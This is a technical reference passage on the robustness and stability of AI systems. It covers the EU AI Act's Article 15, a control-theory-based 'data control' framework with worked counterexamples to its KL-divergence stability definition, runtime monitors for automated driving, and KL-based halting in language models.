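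NPA 2025-07 responds to the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system and its surroundings. The article does not use the word "stability".

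The Act requires developers of systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a system that ranks job applicants might learn from the careers of those who were hired. If it wrongly ranks one group low, employers hire few people from that group, and the system gets little evidence of its mistake. The typing-error test could not detect this, because it treats each input as independent. EASA avoids the problem for now by refusing systems that learn in operation.

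Under the Act's original timetable, Article 15 would have applied from August 2026 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Council gave final approval to changes in the AI rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Article 15 therefore probably won't bind developers before December 2027.

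The changes also took machinery out of the high-risk rules that apply directly. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, write that the Commission has until August 2028 to move the safeguards into the separate law on machinery. They fear a gap in the safeguards until then for systems such as a forklift's emergency brake that must recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act during the transition, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

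Those standards matter because a developer who follows a harmonised European standard can presume compliance with the legal requirements it covers. They are still in development, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency about the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until the standards are finished, developers have to decide for themselves what level of robustness is "appropriate" under Article 15, much as the clinic had to choose its own 2%.

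## Sorting AI systems by memory before asking about stability

The clinic's typing-error test runs each message separately. That is enough if the model keeps nothing from one message to the next. A model with memory might sort the same message correctly in the morning and wrongly an hour later. Ullrich and colleagues therefore want developers to establish whether a system has memory before choosing which properties to test.

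Control engineers sort systems into general classes, such as time-varying and time-invariant, and define stability and robustness in general terms before working out the details for each class. Most AI safety methods, however, fit a single architecture or application, so a new architecture tends to need new methods. As an alternative, Ullrich and colleagues propose data control, a programme for analysing AI systems using classes and properties modelled on control theory. The name reverses "data-driven control", in which engineers use data and AI methods to build better controllers. Data control requires observable inputs and outputs and a detailed specification of what the system should do and where.

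### The principle of statistical dynamics

The classes rest on what Ullrich and colleagues call the principle of statistical dynamics: the input-output relationship of a task can itself change over time. They write

dP(Y|X)/dt = F(𝒳, CAU, LV, CF, I, CTX, TSK, E, t),

where F is the unspecified function mentioned earlier. Their example of predators and prey makes its arguments more concrete. A standard model of the two populations is

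dX₁/dt = X₁(ε₁ − γ₁X₂)
dX₂/dt = −X₂(ε₂ − γ₂X₁),

where X₁ is the number of prey and X₂ the number of predators. Prey reproduce at the rate ε₁ and predators eat them at the rate γ₁. Predators die at the rate ε₂, and γ₂ is the rate at which eating prey lets them reproduce. The task is to predict both populations from past and current counts.

Both populations rise and fall, but that alone does not change P(Y|X). As long as the four rates stay fixed, the same counts always lead to the same forecast. Suppose there are 1,000 prey and 20 predators, with ε₁ = 0.5 and γ₁ = 0.02 per year. The prey then increase by 1,000 × (0.5 − 0.02 × 20) = 100 a year. If a disease lowers ε₁ to 0.3, the correct forecast for the same counts becomes a decrease of 100 a year.

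The arguments of F are meant to cover everything that could cause such a change:

- 𝒳 stands for the observable inputs, here the counts.
- CAU stands for the causal relationships, which would change if a second species of predator arrived.
- LV and CF stand for latent variables and confounders, such as an unnoticed disease that affects reproduction.
- I stands for interventions, such as people culling one of the species.
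- CTX stands for the context, such as the season.
- TSK stands for the conditions of the task, which Ullrich and colleagues don't expect to change in this example.
- E and t stand for the environment and time in general.

The categories overlap. A change in what the predators eat could count as a change in the task or in the causal relationships, and Ullrich and colleagues accept that the factors cannot always be separated.

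The example also shows why P(Y|X) is a convenient common description. The equations describe which species eats which and how fast, while a causal graph shows only which eats which. The equations and a recurrent network trained on the counts both forecast those counts, so we can compare their forecasts even though we can't compare the two models term by term.

### Static, non-stationary and dynamic systems

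Each of the three classes makes a different assumption about how the relationship changes. A static AI system assumes that it doesn't:

P(Y|X)[t+1] = P(Y|X)[t] for all t.

A static population forecaster would take this year's counts and apply the same rates for ever. Ullrich and colleagues class ordinary feed-forward networks as static, along with YOLO, a widely used object detector. They say that dP(Y|X)/dt is "constant" for such systems, but it has to be zero, because a relationship that changes at a steady rate is not static.

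A non-stationary AI system adapts, but it has no internal memory. All the information it needs for adapting comes with the current input:

P(Y|X)[t] = f(X[t]).

A forecaster of this kind might receive the last five years of counts with every query and infer from them that the prey are breeding less. Conditional neural processes, which receive a few solved examples with each question, are also of this kind, as are transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer's attention mechanism computes from each input how strongly the parts of that input should influence one another, and nothing carries over to the next input.

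A dynamic AI system has an internal memory h that its inputs keep updating:

P(Y|X)[t+1] = f(P(Y|X)[t], h[t]), with h[t+1] = g(h[t], X[t]).

A dynamic forecaster would receive one new population count a year and keep its own running estimate of the breeding rate. Recurrent networks are the standard example of a dynamic system. Other examples are neural Turing machines, which read from and write to a memory bank, and reinforcement learning systems that keep revising their estimates of how good each situation is. A system that logs past data but never uses it to adjust its behaviour is not dynamic.

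The name of an architecture is not enough to classify a system. Neural attention memory, for example, is an attention mechanism that can read and write stored information, and Ullrich and colleagues count networks that use it as dynamic if their input-output relationship varies over time. An engineer therefore has to examine the particular design, even though data control is supposed to work without knowledge of a system's internals. A tester working from outside can prove that a system has memory by showing that the same input gives different output distributions after different histories. But no finite number of trials can prove that a system has no memory, because its behaviour might change only after a history the tester never tried.

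### Where the boundaries are unclear

Whether a system is static or non-stationary depends on what counts as its input. If X means all five years of counts that the forecaster receives, the same X always produces the same forecast, so the system meets the definition of static. It is non-stationary only if X means the latest count and the earlier counts are context. The same applies to any transformer with frozen weights. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that every system's output depends on its input, but their formula doesn't separate the query from the part of the input that changes how the system responds to it. A developer who uses these classes should state how they make that split.

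The definition of dynamic systems raises a different problem. Hopfield networks store patterns in their weights and recover a complete pattern from a damaged one by repeatedly updating their units. Ullrich and colleagues exclude them because the stored patterns stay fixed in use and each recall starts afresh. In data control, "dynamic" refers to change from one use of a system to the next, so a process that finishes within a single use doesn't count. Yet the recall has a state and equilibria. In the standard version, with symmetric connections and one unit updating at a time, it also has an energy that never rises, so Lyapunov's method applies directly and a control engineer would call the recall stable.

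A similar question arises for transformers when their outputs are fed back as inputs, especially because Ullrich and colleagues also count autoregressive models, which build on their own earlier outputs, as systems with memory.

Despite these problems, the classification is useful for planning tests. Suppose a system accepts ten possible inputs. If it has no memory, a tester can cover them all with ten trials in any order, plus repeats to measure random variation. If its answer can depend on the last five inputs, the tester has 100,000 sequences to consider. Developers have often avoided this extra work by training a static network to predict only the next change in the state of a dynamic process.

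The class also matters for a safety monitor, a separate program that watches a system in use. The monitor can treat any change in a static system's input-output relationship as a warning. On a non-stationary system, the same monitor would raise a false alarm whenever the system correctly adapted to a new context.

### Why only dynamic systems get the word stability

Ullrich and colleagues define three properties and assign them by class.

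| Class | Examples in automated driving | Properties to test |
|---|---|---|
| Static | YOLO for detecting objects | Robustness |
| Non-stationary | Transformers that predict how other road users will move | Robustness, sensitivity |
| Dynamic | Recurrent networks that predict how pedestrians in a crowd will move | Robustness, sensitivity, stability |

A system is robust if specified circumstances leave its input-output relationship unchanged. It is sensitive if other specified circumstances change that relationship by the right amount. It is stable if, between disturbances, the relationship never changes more in one step than it did in the step before. The paper calls this AI dynamics stability.

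They reserve the word "stable" for dynamic systems partly because developers who want more autonomy are turning to systems with memory, such as recurrent world models, learned simulators that a machine can use to plan ahead. Such a system might give the same predictions in two cities and still behave erratically for a minute after a pedestrian disappears behind a van. If engineers already use "stable" to mean that predictions are the same in both cities, they need another word to describe the second problem.

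This seems a good reason to separate the two ideas. Shift stability then counts as a kind of robustness. Ullrich and colleagues say that their version, unlike that of Subbaswamy and colleagues, needs neither a causal graph nor low-dimensional data, so it can apply to images. However, a developer could use the graph to deduce that a distribution would stay the same in environments nobody had visited. Without a graph, most of the evidence has to come from testing.

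### Circumstance robustness

Let Γ be a list of factors that should not matter, each with a permitted range. A system has circumstance robustness if, for any two circumstances γ₁ and γ₂ within those ranges,

P_γ₁(Y|X) = P_γ₂(Y|X).

For an object detector, the list might include sensor noise, sensor drift and the camera's mounting angle. A manufacturer's tolerance for that angle can serve directly as the permitted range. Ullrich and colleagues consider it a main advantage that developers have to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave hidden in their datasets. They infer that a system with this property will keep performing as specified.

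The tests of this definition and of the sensitivity definition that follows are this reference's own analysis.

The definition's usefulness depends on what X stands for. If X is the image that reaches a frozen detector, practically any frozen detector meets the definition, because the same image gives the same output distribution in fog or clear weather. The definition becomes useful if X is the scene in front of the car, because fog can change the image of the same scene and therefore the detector's output.

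Even on the first reading, exact equality can fail for trivial reasons. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain that the same prompt can produce different outputs because servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the outputs of commercial language models can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. If a developer listed server load in Γ, a model could fail because of a rounding error.

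Finite data also cannot confirm that two distributions are exactly equal. Suppose a detector recognises pedestrians in 90.0% of clear scenes and 90.1% of foggy ones. A tester would need about 1.4 million scenes of each kind for an 80% chance of noticing the difference. A difference ten times smaller would take about a hundred times as many scenes, and however many the tester used, some differences would still be too small to notice reliably.

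The problem is worse for recordings from the road, where no scene repeats exactly. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a theorem for continuous inputs like these. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every possible pair of equal conditional distributions, it also detects any real difference at most 5% of the time. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random. When outputs differ between foggy and clear days, the cause might be the fog or some fine detail of the scenes, so a tester has to rule out some possibilities in advance, for example by assuming that outputs vary smoothly with the scene.

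A controlled experiment avoids this difficulty. Shah and Peters note that testing becomes possible when the tester already knows how one of the two variables depends on the input. The tester can arrange this by tossing a coin for each recorded scene to decide whether to add simulated fog. If the inputs come from a short list, the tester can also examine each one separately.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a short list of prompts to test whether companies that offer access to an open language model serve the original. The test samples answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy, and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. It reports a difference if answers from different sources match clearly less often than answers from the same source. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each,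 it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. It flagged 11 of the 31 commercial services tested in summer 2024.

The other 20 services may still differ from the original, because the test was much weaker when the only change was storing numbers with 16 bits instead of 32. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later test that ranks the service's output against about 100 outputs from a trusted copy. The ranks should be evenly spread if the service and the copy have the same output distribution. Like the earlier test, this one can find a difference but cannot prove that there is none.

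Setting a tolerance would solve much of this. Suppose a detector recognises pedestrians in 90% of 10,000 clear scenes and in 90% of 10,000 scenes with simulated fog. The true rates then differ by less than about 0.8 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A developer could decide in advance whether a difference of that size is acceptable, much as ISO requires for its thresholds.

A detector that always reports an empty road would pass with or without a tolerance, like the program that marks every message as routine. Performance tests would reveal the detector's failure, and Ullrich and colleagues intend their properties to supplement those tests.

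Robustness also doesn't guarantee that a system keeps performing as specified. Suppose a detector makes errors in 1% of daytime scenes and 20% of night scenes, in every city. If 10% of scenes are at night, its overall error rate is 2.9%. In a city where half the scenes are at night, the rate rises to 10.5%, although P(Y|X) is the same in both cities. The system is sure to keep performing as specified only if the mix of inputs also stays the same or the specification sets an error limit for each kind of scene.

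### Circumstance sensitivity

A system that ignores everything would be useless. A planner should react if a child on the pavement turns towards the road, and a model of a vehicle's motion should take account of its load. For each factor λ that ought to matter, the developer sets a threshold τ, a ratio α and a tolerance ε. For any two values of the factor that differ by δ > τ, circumstance sensitivity requires

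(α − ε)δ/τ < KL < (α + ε)δ/τ,

where KL is the divergence between the output distributions for the two values. Twice the change in the factor should produce about twice the divergence.

This rules out some very reasonable models. Suppose a model predicts the stopping distance of a van as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and its mean rises by 1.3 metres for every extra 100 kilograms of load. By the formula for normal distributions with the same variance, the divergence then grows with the square of the change in load. With τ = 100 kilograms, α = 1 and ε = 0.2, the results are:

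| Change in load | Permitted divergence | Actual divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 kg | 0.88 to 1.32 | 1.02 | Pass |
| 140 kg | 1.12 to 1.68 | 1.66 | Pass |
| 200 kg | 1.60 to 2.40 | 3.38 | Fail |
| 400 kg | 3.20 to 4.80 | 13.52 | Fail |

Choosing a different slope can't fix this. If the mean follows the factor linearly, the divergence is c(δ/τ)² for some constant c, and the condition becomes

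0.8/c < δ/τ < 1.2/c.

The largest change that meets the condition is therefore at most 1.5 times the smallest. Since the condition applies to every change above 100 kilograms, the model can meet it only if the load never varies by more than 150 kilograms, but a delivery van's load varies by far more.

Even a curved relationship fails when the standard deviation is fixed. With loads of 0, 200 and 400 kilograms, each 200-kilogram step has to move the mean by between 1.79 and 2.19 standard deviations. If both steps go in the same direction, they add up to at least 3.58 standard deviations, so the divergence between the empty van and the fullest one is at least 6.4, above the limit of 4.8 for a 400-kilogram change. If the steps go in opposite directions, they nearly cancel, and the divergence is far below the required minimum of 3.2.

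Using the square root of the divergence would fix the definition for models like this one, because the square root grows in proportion to the change in the mean. It wouldn't help with a planner that always commits to a single action. If the planner switches from driving on with certainty to braking with certainty, the KL divergence is infinite, because the second distribution gives zero probability to an action that had probability one in the first. If it doesn't switch, the divergence is zero. Neither value can fall within the required band. For such systems it would be simpler to specify the action itself, such as braking when the child steps within a metre of the kerb.

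The divergence also doesn't record the direction of a change. A faulty model whose predicted stopping distance fell by 1.3 metres for every extra 100 kilograms would get the same results in the table. The developer has to check separately that the predicted distance increases with mass.

### Checking the properties in use

Data control is also meant for systems already in operation. Ullrich and colleagues outline three additions to such systems, mostly with examples from driving.

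The first checks whether the current input is within the specification. If a car's perception fails, a worst-case planner would assume obstacles everywhere and make an emergency stop that surprises the drivers behind. They suggest recording the last few moments and using that record to construct likely hazards, such as another car merging on a motorway. The planner can then plan a stop that accounts for them.

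The second monitors robustness, sensitivity and stability by comparing recent inputs and outputs with the development data. Ullrich and colleagues liken it to an observer, a standard tool in control engineering for estimating quantities that can't be measured directly. The theorem by Shah and Peters is a serious obstacle to monitoring exact robustness this way, because a car on the road can't randomize the weather.

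The third check compares the car's earlier predictions about other road users with what they then did. If the two differ a lot, the car should drive more cautiously, whether the model was wrong or someone broke the rules. This check looks the easiest to build, since the car can see what happened a few seconds after each prediction and doesn't have to compare whole distributions.

Ullrich and colleagues leave building and evaluating these ideas to future work. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) cites the control-theory approach as a complementary perspective on safety assurance and adds that many research questions about AI safety are still open.

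## AI dynamics stability: the definition and a test of it

Ullrich and colleagues apply the term AI dynamics stability only to systems with memory. It concerns how such a system behaves after a disturbance. For example, a tracker might lose a pedestrian behind a van, and its estimates might jump when the pedestrian reappears. The tracker is stable in this sense if each later change in its input-output relationship is no larger than the one before it.

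### The definition

The size of each change is the KL divergence between the relationship now and one step earlier:

D[t] = KL(P(Y|X)[t] ‖ P(Y|X)[t−1]).

The system is AI dynamics stable if

D[t+1] − D[t] ≤ 0

at every step t, except when a change in circumstances affects the relationship.

Suppose the tracker describes a pedestrian's position by a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The pedestrian reappears at step 0, standing still, 4 metres from the tracker's estimate. The tracker halves its error at each step, so it moves its estimate by 2 metres, then 1, then 0.5. D was zero while nothing changed, and for these three moves it is 2, 0.5 and 0.125. The rise from 0 to 2 doesn't count, because the reappearance caused it. D falls after that, so the tracker passes.

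Ullrich and colleagues give an example for each of three driving tasks:

- **Tracking.** A tracker keeps a record, called a track, for each object around the car. It should remain stable when a track begins because an object comes into view, and when one ends.
- **Predicting motion.** A predictor uses its memory to handle road users it temporarily can't see. It is stable if D shrinks after the interruption.
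- **Planning.** A planner with a memory of the scene can model how road users affect one another over time. Analysing its stability would describe how it reacts, which should improve risk assessment.

### The argument from Lyapunov functions

The definition is modeled on the condition that a Lyapunov function never increases along a trajectory. Ullrich and colleagues argue that P(Y|X) represents the overall state of a dynamic AI system. The KL divergence is never negative, and it covers the entire state because it compares whole distributions. They conclude that the divergence is an admissible Lyapunov function and that a system meeting the condition is stable as t → ∞.

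This would be useful if it worked, because an engineer could check the condition while the system is running, without knowing the system's equations or its equilibrium.

It does work for the simplest systems. In x[t+1] = ax[t], with an output normally distributed around x with variance 1, each step is |a| times as long as the one before, so D is multiplied by a² every time. The condition holds exactly when a is between −1 and 1, which is also when zero is a stable equilibrium in Lyapunov's sense. The unstable loop x[t+1] = −1.5x[t] from an earlier section fails the condition, as it should.

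### Three counterexamples

The counterexamples, repairs and sample-size calculations in this section are this reference's own analysis, except where the text names a source.

In each example the output is normally distributed with variance 1, so D is half the square of the change in the mean. Nothing disturbs the system after the start.

| Mean at step t | What the mean does | D from step 1 onwards | AI dynamics stable? |
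|---|---|---|---|
| t | Moves by 1 at every step | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t | Slows down but grows without limit | 0.5, 0.125, 0.056, 0.031, 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.95ᵗ cos(πt/4) | Swings around zero and settles there | 0.054, 0.226, 0.184, 0.022, 0.036 | No |

The steadily moving mean satisfies the condition because the condition allows D to stay constant. A position estimate could therefore drift one metre further from the truth at every step, forever, and still count as stable.

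Requiring D to fall wouldn't solve this. For the slowing mean, D falls at every step and tends to zero, but the mean still eventually exceeds any limit. It is about 7.5 after a thousand steps and 14.4 after a million, when D is 5 × 10⁻¹³.

The swinging mean is asymptotically stable, like a pendulum with friction, and is within 0.006 of zero by step 100. D still rises and falls with every swing, because the mean moves fastest in the middle of a swing and slows down at either end.

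The definition is therefore too loose for some systems and too strict for others. A different threshold for D can't fix both.

### Step size and distance from equilibrium

All three results have the same cause. D measures how far the output distribution moved in the last step, while a Lyapunov function measures how far the state still is from equilibrium. Even if D never rises, the state may not be getting closer to equilibrium.

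The length of a step, D, can be a valid Lyapunov function under stricter conditions. Suppose a system has no inputs, its whole state can be recovered from its output distribution, and no state near the equilibrium, other than the equilibrium itself, stays fixed. D then depends only on the state, and it is zero at the equilibrium and positive nearby. If D never rises, Lyapunov's argument applies, given the usual continuity assumptions. Control engineers use a similar construction called Krasovskii's method.

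The counterexamples don't meet these conditions. The steadily moving mean has no equilibrium. The slowing mean could come from a memory that stores a step length s and replaces it with s/(1 + s) at each step, which turns 1 into 1/2 and then 1/3. If s is 0, the system stays where it is, so every equilibrium has others right beside it.

The swinging mean shows only part of its system's state. The memory could hold two numbers, the coordinates of a point that rotates 45 degrees around zero and moves 5% closer to it at each step. The sum of their squares falls by almost 10% per step, so it is a proper Lyapunov function. If the output showed both numbers, D would fall from 0.280 to 0.252 to 0.228 and the system would pass, so the same memory can pass or fail depending on which outputs an engineer watches.

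### Hidden memory and unspecified inputs

P(Y|X) can't be the whole state of a dynamic system, because the definition of such a system also includes the memory h. Suppose a number in memory starts at 1 and doubles at every step, and the output changes only when that number passes a million. D is zero until this happens at step 20. The change breaks the condition, which covers all later time, but a test that ends at step 15 would not detect it. An engineer who could read the memory would notice the problem almost immediately.

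P(Y|X) also contains a separate output distribution for every input, and the definition doesn't specify how to combine them. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem by averaging the KL divergence over a fixed reference set of inputs. But an average can hide a serious change. If D falls from 0.10 to 0.09 for 99 inputs and rises from 0.10 to 1.00 for one, the average still falls slightly. For safety, it would be better to also report D for the worst input.

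Many systems return a single answer instead of a distribution. D is then infinite whenever the answer changes, even from 10.0 metres to 10.1, as it is for the planner that switches from driving on to braking. For numerical outputs, we can avoid this by treating each number as the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ. D is then the squared step divided by 2σ². Changing σ scales every D equally, so whatever its value, the system passes if and only if its steps never get longer. This method doesn't work for labels, since there is no halfway point between "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

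### Which moments are exempt

The exemption for changed circumstances is necessary because a useful tracker has to react when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. But in traffic, something changes in almost every camera frame. If every change counts, every moment may be exempt, and then even a system that behaves erratically passes.

If a developer exempts only listed events, such as an object appearing or disappearing, a good tracker can fail the test for correctly following other changes. If a pedestrian moves 1.0 metre in one step and 1.2 metres in the next, an accurate estimate also moves further, and D rises.

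The timing causes trouble too. The definition exempts the moment of the change, but a system with memory often reacts later. Consider a filter that smooths its input twice, so that it doesn't overreact to one bad measurement:

h[t+1] = 0.5h[t] + 0.5u[t]
m[t+1] = 0.5m[t] + 0.5h[t]

Both values start at 0, and at step 0 the input u jumps to 8 and stays there. The output mean m goes 0, 0, 2, 4, 5.5, 6.5 and approaches 8 without overshooting. From step 1, D is 0, 2, 2, 1.125, 0.5. Its rise from 0 to 2 comes one step after the exempt moment, so this well-behaved filter fails the test. The developer could exempt a fixed settling period after each event, but would have to choose its length before the test. Otherwise, the developer could excuse any failure by extending the period.

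### Measuring the distance to a reference

One repair is to replace D with the distance to a reference distribution P\*, the one to which the system ought to return:

V[t] = KL(P(Y|X)[t] ‖ P\*).

If P\* has mean 0, V is half the square of the current mean. V grows for both the steadily moving mean and the slowing mean, so both now fail.

The definition needs a further change to allow for the swinging mean. For that mean, V starts at 0.5 and goes to 0.226, 0, 0.184 and 0.332, rising again because the mean passes through zero. It would therefore still fail a rule that V must never rise. It would be better to require V to stay at or below a limit that shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. Here V never exceeds 0.5 × 0.9025ᵗ, so the swinging mean passes.

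*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization* measures how far each successive version of a personalised language model diverges from the base model. Because this reference stays fixed, small changes that add up remain visible. The base model is a natural reference for drift, though it doesn't necessarily give the best answers.

A tracker has no such fixed reference, because the right answer moves with the pedestrian. Its developers could instead run two copies of the tracker on the same recording and add a simulated interruption to one. If the interruption leaves their means 8 metres apart and the gap then halves at each step, the divergence between them goes 32, 8, 2, 0.5 (again with variance 1). This convergence is a form of incremental stability, so the test works even if the inputs keep changing, and developers don't have to decide which moments to exempt. The test can only be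 used in development, because a car in traffic has no second tracker receiving the same input without the interruption.

### Adding up the square roots

A different repair keeps D but limits how much change can accumulate. It requires

√D[1] + √D[2] + √D[3] + …

to have a finite sum after the last disturbance.

The reason for the square roots is Pinsker's inequality, which Hsieh, Wang and Kung (2025), in *EDIT*, use for a related purpose:

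TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2).

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the KL divergence, it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between the distributions at two steps is at most the sum of the distances between consecutive steps from one to the other. If the square roots have a finite sum, the sum of the remaining terms shrinks towards zero. The distributions at any two late steps are then very close, so the sequence converges.

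The sum of the square roots is infinite for the steadily moving mean, where each is about 0.71, and for the slowing mean, where they are about 0.71/t. The swinging mean travels about 9.8 units in total, which gives a finite sum of about 6.9. Adding up D without taking square roots wouldn't be enough, because the slowing mean would then have a finite sum of about 0.82.

A system can converge after a large excursion, or converge to a wrong answer. To limit excursions, a developer could cap the sum of √(D/2). If that sum stays below 0.1 after a disturbance, the probability of "pedestrian ahead" can't move more than 10 percentage points from its value when the summing began.

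The finite-sum condition also rejects some sensible systems. Suppose the error and standard deviation of a tracker's estimate both halve at every step. The estimate converges on the right position, but each new distribution is half as wide as the last and D stays at 0.44, so the sum is infinite. In practice, sensor noise would usually stop the standard deviation from shrinking indefinitely.

No finite recording can show that an infinite sum is finite, so an engineer needs an assumption about the future. Oba, Bollegala and colleagues (2026), in *Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding*, assume that D shrinks by at least a fixed factor ρ < 1 at each step:

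D[t+1] ≤ ρD[t].

This is the inequality from AI dynamics stability with an extra factor, ρ, which limits how far the distribution can move over all later steps. If ρ is 0.81, √(D/2) shrinks by at least 10% per step. Once it has reached 0.01, all later steps together can move the distribution by at most 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.09. The swinging mean converges but fails this stricter condition, so failing it doesn't prove that a system is unstable.

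Oba and colleagues support the assumption with measurements on 16 samples, in which the average divergence fell steadily. This is encouraging, but a steady fall doesn't establish the assumption. D also falls steadily for the slowing mean, yet the ratio between its successive values approaches 1, so there is no fixed factor below 1. *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models* (2025) describes a similar gap for language models that apply the same block of layers repeatedly. The repetitions would converge to a fixed point if the block always brought states closer together, but it is hard to prove that it does in large models.

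### Monitoring a system in use

Ullrich and colleagues intend the online monitor described earlier to check this property too, using a buffer of recent inputs and outputs. Experts can add known limits of the system. Besides raising alarms, the monitor could help developers identify trigger conditions, the circumstances that set off unsafe behaviour. Ullrich and colleagues do not specify how the monitor should estimate D or how much data it needs.

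If the system reports its own probabilities, the monitor can compute a KL divergence between two successive outputs. But the input usually changes between those outputs too, so a prediction might differ because the pedestrian turned round, even if P(Y|X) stayed the same. To separate a change in the input from a change in P(Y|X), the monitor could save the system's memory at each step and feed the same test inputs to both saved versions. That requires access to the memory, but data control is meant to use only inputs and outputs.

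If the monitor receives only individual answers, it has to estimate both distributions from samples. Suppose a system has settled completely, and the monitor estimates its mean from a new batch of outputs at every step. Three successive estimates then differ only by chance, so the second change is equally likely to be larger or smaller than the first. The system therefore appears to break the condition at half of all steps, however large the batches are, so the monitor needs a tolerance.

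Even with a tolerance, small batches of outputs are of little use. In the swinging example, D falls from 0.226 to 0.184 between the second and third steps, and the monitor would need about 5,600 outputs per step to make that difference twice its standard error. A car's predictor typically returns one output per step. At ten steps a second, collecting 100 outputs takes ten seconds, and by then the effect of a brief interruption may be over.

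The estimate is worse for outputs made of many numbers. A predicted path with ten positions a second for six seconds has 60 positions with two coordinates each, or 120 numbers. Suppose each number has an independent error with a known variance of 1, and the monitor has 100 samples from each of two steps. Even if nothing has changed between the steps, the estimated divergence averages about 1.2, compared with 0.01 for an output of a single number.

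Rare outcomes cause a different problem. If an outcome has a probability of 1% and the monitor takes 100 samples at each step, it has a 23% chance of appearing in the later batch but not the earlier one. A direct estimate of D from the observed frequencies is then infinite. Smoothing the frequencies avoids this, but the result then depends partly on how much smoothing the engineer chose.

Hsieh and colleagues handle a related difficulty by comparing only the items present at both steps and rescaling their probabilities. A car could do the same with the objects it tracks when a new one appears, but the comparison would then leave out the new object, which might be a child who has just run into the road.

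### Tests since the proposal

There seems to be no published test of AI dynamics stability. In May 2026, none of the nine titles on Ullrich's publication list at FAU, the university where he works, suggested one. Ullrich and colleagues' January 2026 review of automated driving didn't test it either.

The closest work from the same group is *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025), by Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen. Their method, TrustMHE, adapts a technique from control engineering to estimate how reliable an AI component is, using a sliding window of its recent record. They applied it to predicting and planning vehicle paths. The method doesn't check whether D ever rises.

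Language model researchers have also tested step-to-step KL divergence as a way to decide when a model can stop computing. These steps occur within a single use of the model, so most of the processes would not make a system dynamic in the sense of data control. The tests still show how well a small D predicts that little will change later.

Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that can repeat the same layers as often as a question requires. It stops when the KL divergence between the output distributions of two successive repetitions falls below a threshold, which *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) gives as 0.0005. *Looped Transformers* (2026) calls this kind of measure "prediction stability" and distinguishes it from measures of how the updates themselves change. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, a criterion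 based on changes in the updates did better than the KL rule in a small model.

A large change can stay below a low threshold if it happens slowly. *KLASS* (2025) proves that if a distribution moves by a total variation distance of Δ over M steps, the average divergence per step is at least 2Δ²/M². For a move of 0.5 over 100 steps, that minimum is only 0.00005. Suppose a model's probability that a message is urgent rises from 25% to 75% in 100 equal steps. Each step has a D of between 0.00005 and 0.00007, so a model that stops when D is below 0.0005 would stop after the first step and miss nearly all of the change.

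Hsieh and colleagues worked with diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. Their method stops when D has stayed below a threshold for several steps in a row. It applies D to a distribution that shows how closely each visible token matches patterns from training, rather than to the output probabilities. The method reduced the number of steps by between 11.8% and 68.3%. On an arithmetic puzzle it raised accuracy from 20.7% to 31.6%, apparently because further steps would have overwritten correct answers. But on long answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.2%. Hsieh and colleagues explain that long chains of reasoning often stabilise before they are complete.

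They also prove a limit on how far the distribution can have moved during the quiet period. If D is at most δ for Ω steps, the total variation distance is at most Ω√(δ/2). With the settings they used at the start of each answer, δ = 0.05 and Ω = 6, the limit is 0.95. The distance can never exceed 1, so this limit rules out almost nothing. Lowering it to 0.05 over six steps would require a δ of about 0.00014.

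In experiments by Oba and colleagues, a diffusion model stops recomputing a word position when D there falls below a threshold and the model is confident enough. This roughly halved the computation. At a threshold of 0.0005, perplexity, measured by a separate language model, rose by 4% for texts of 512 tokens generated in 512 steps and by 31% for texts of 64 tokens. For the shorter texts, it still rose by 15% with a threshold ten thousand times lower. Oba and colleagues think most of the differences are harmless changes in wording, and the method did not worsen results in a small test on writing code. But they warn that a stable distribution doesn't guarantee that the meaning of the text is settled.

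## Stability of loops that contain a learned model

AI dynamics stability concerns models that have their own memory, but a model without memory can also be part of a system that changes over time. The controller u = −2x from an earlier section stores nothing, yet the state of the machine it controls diverges. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation for language models. Developers originally trained them to predict the next token in fixed text, but an agent has to maintain its state between steps. That state is often text kept outside the model, such as a transcript or a file of notes.

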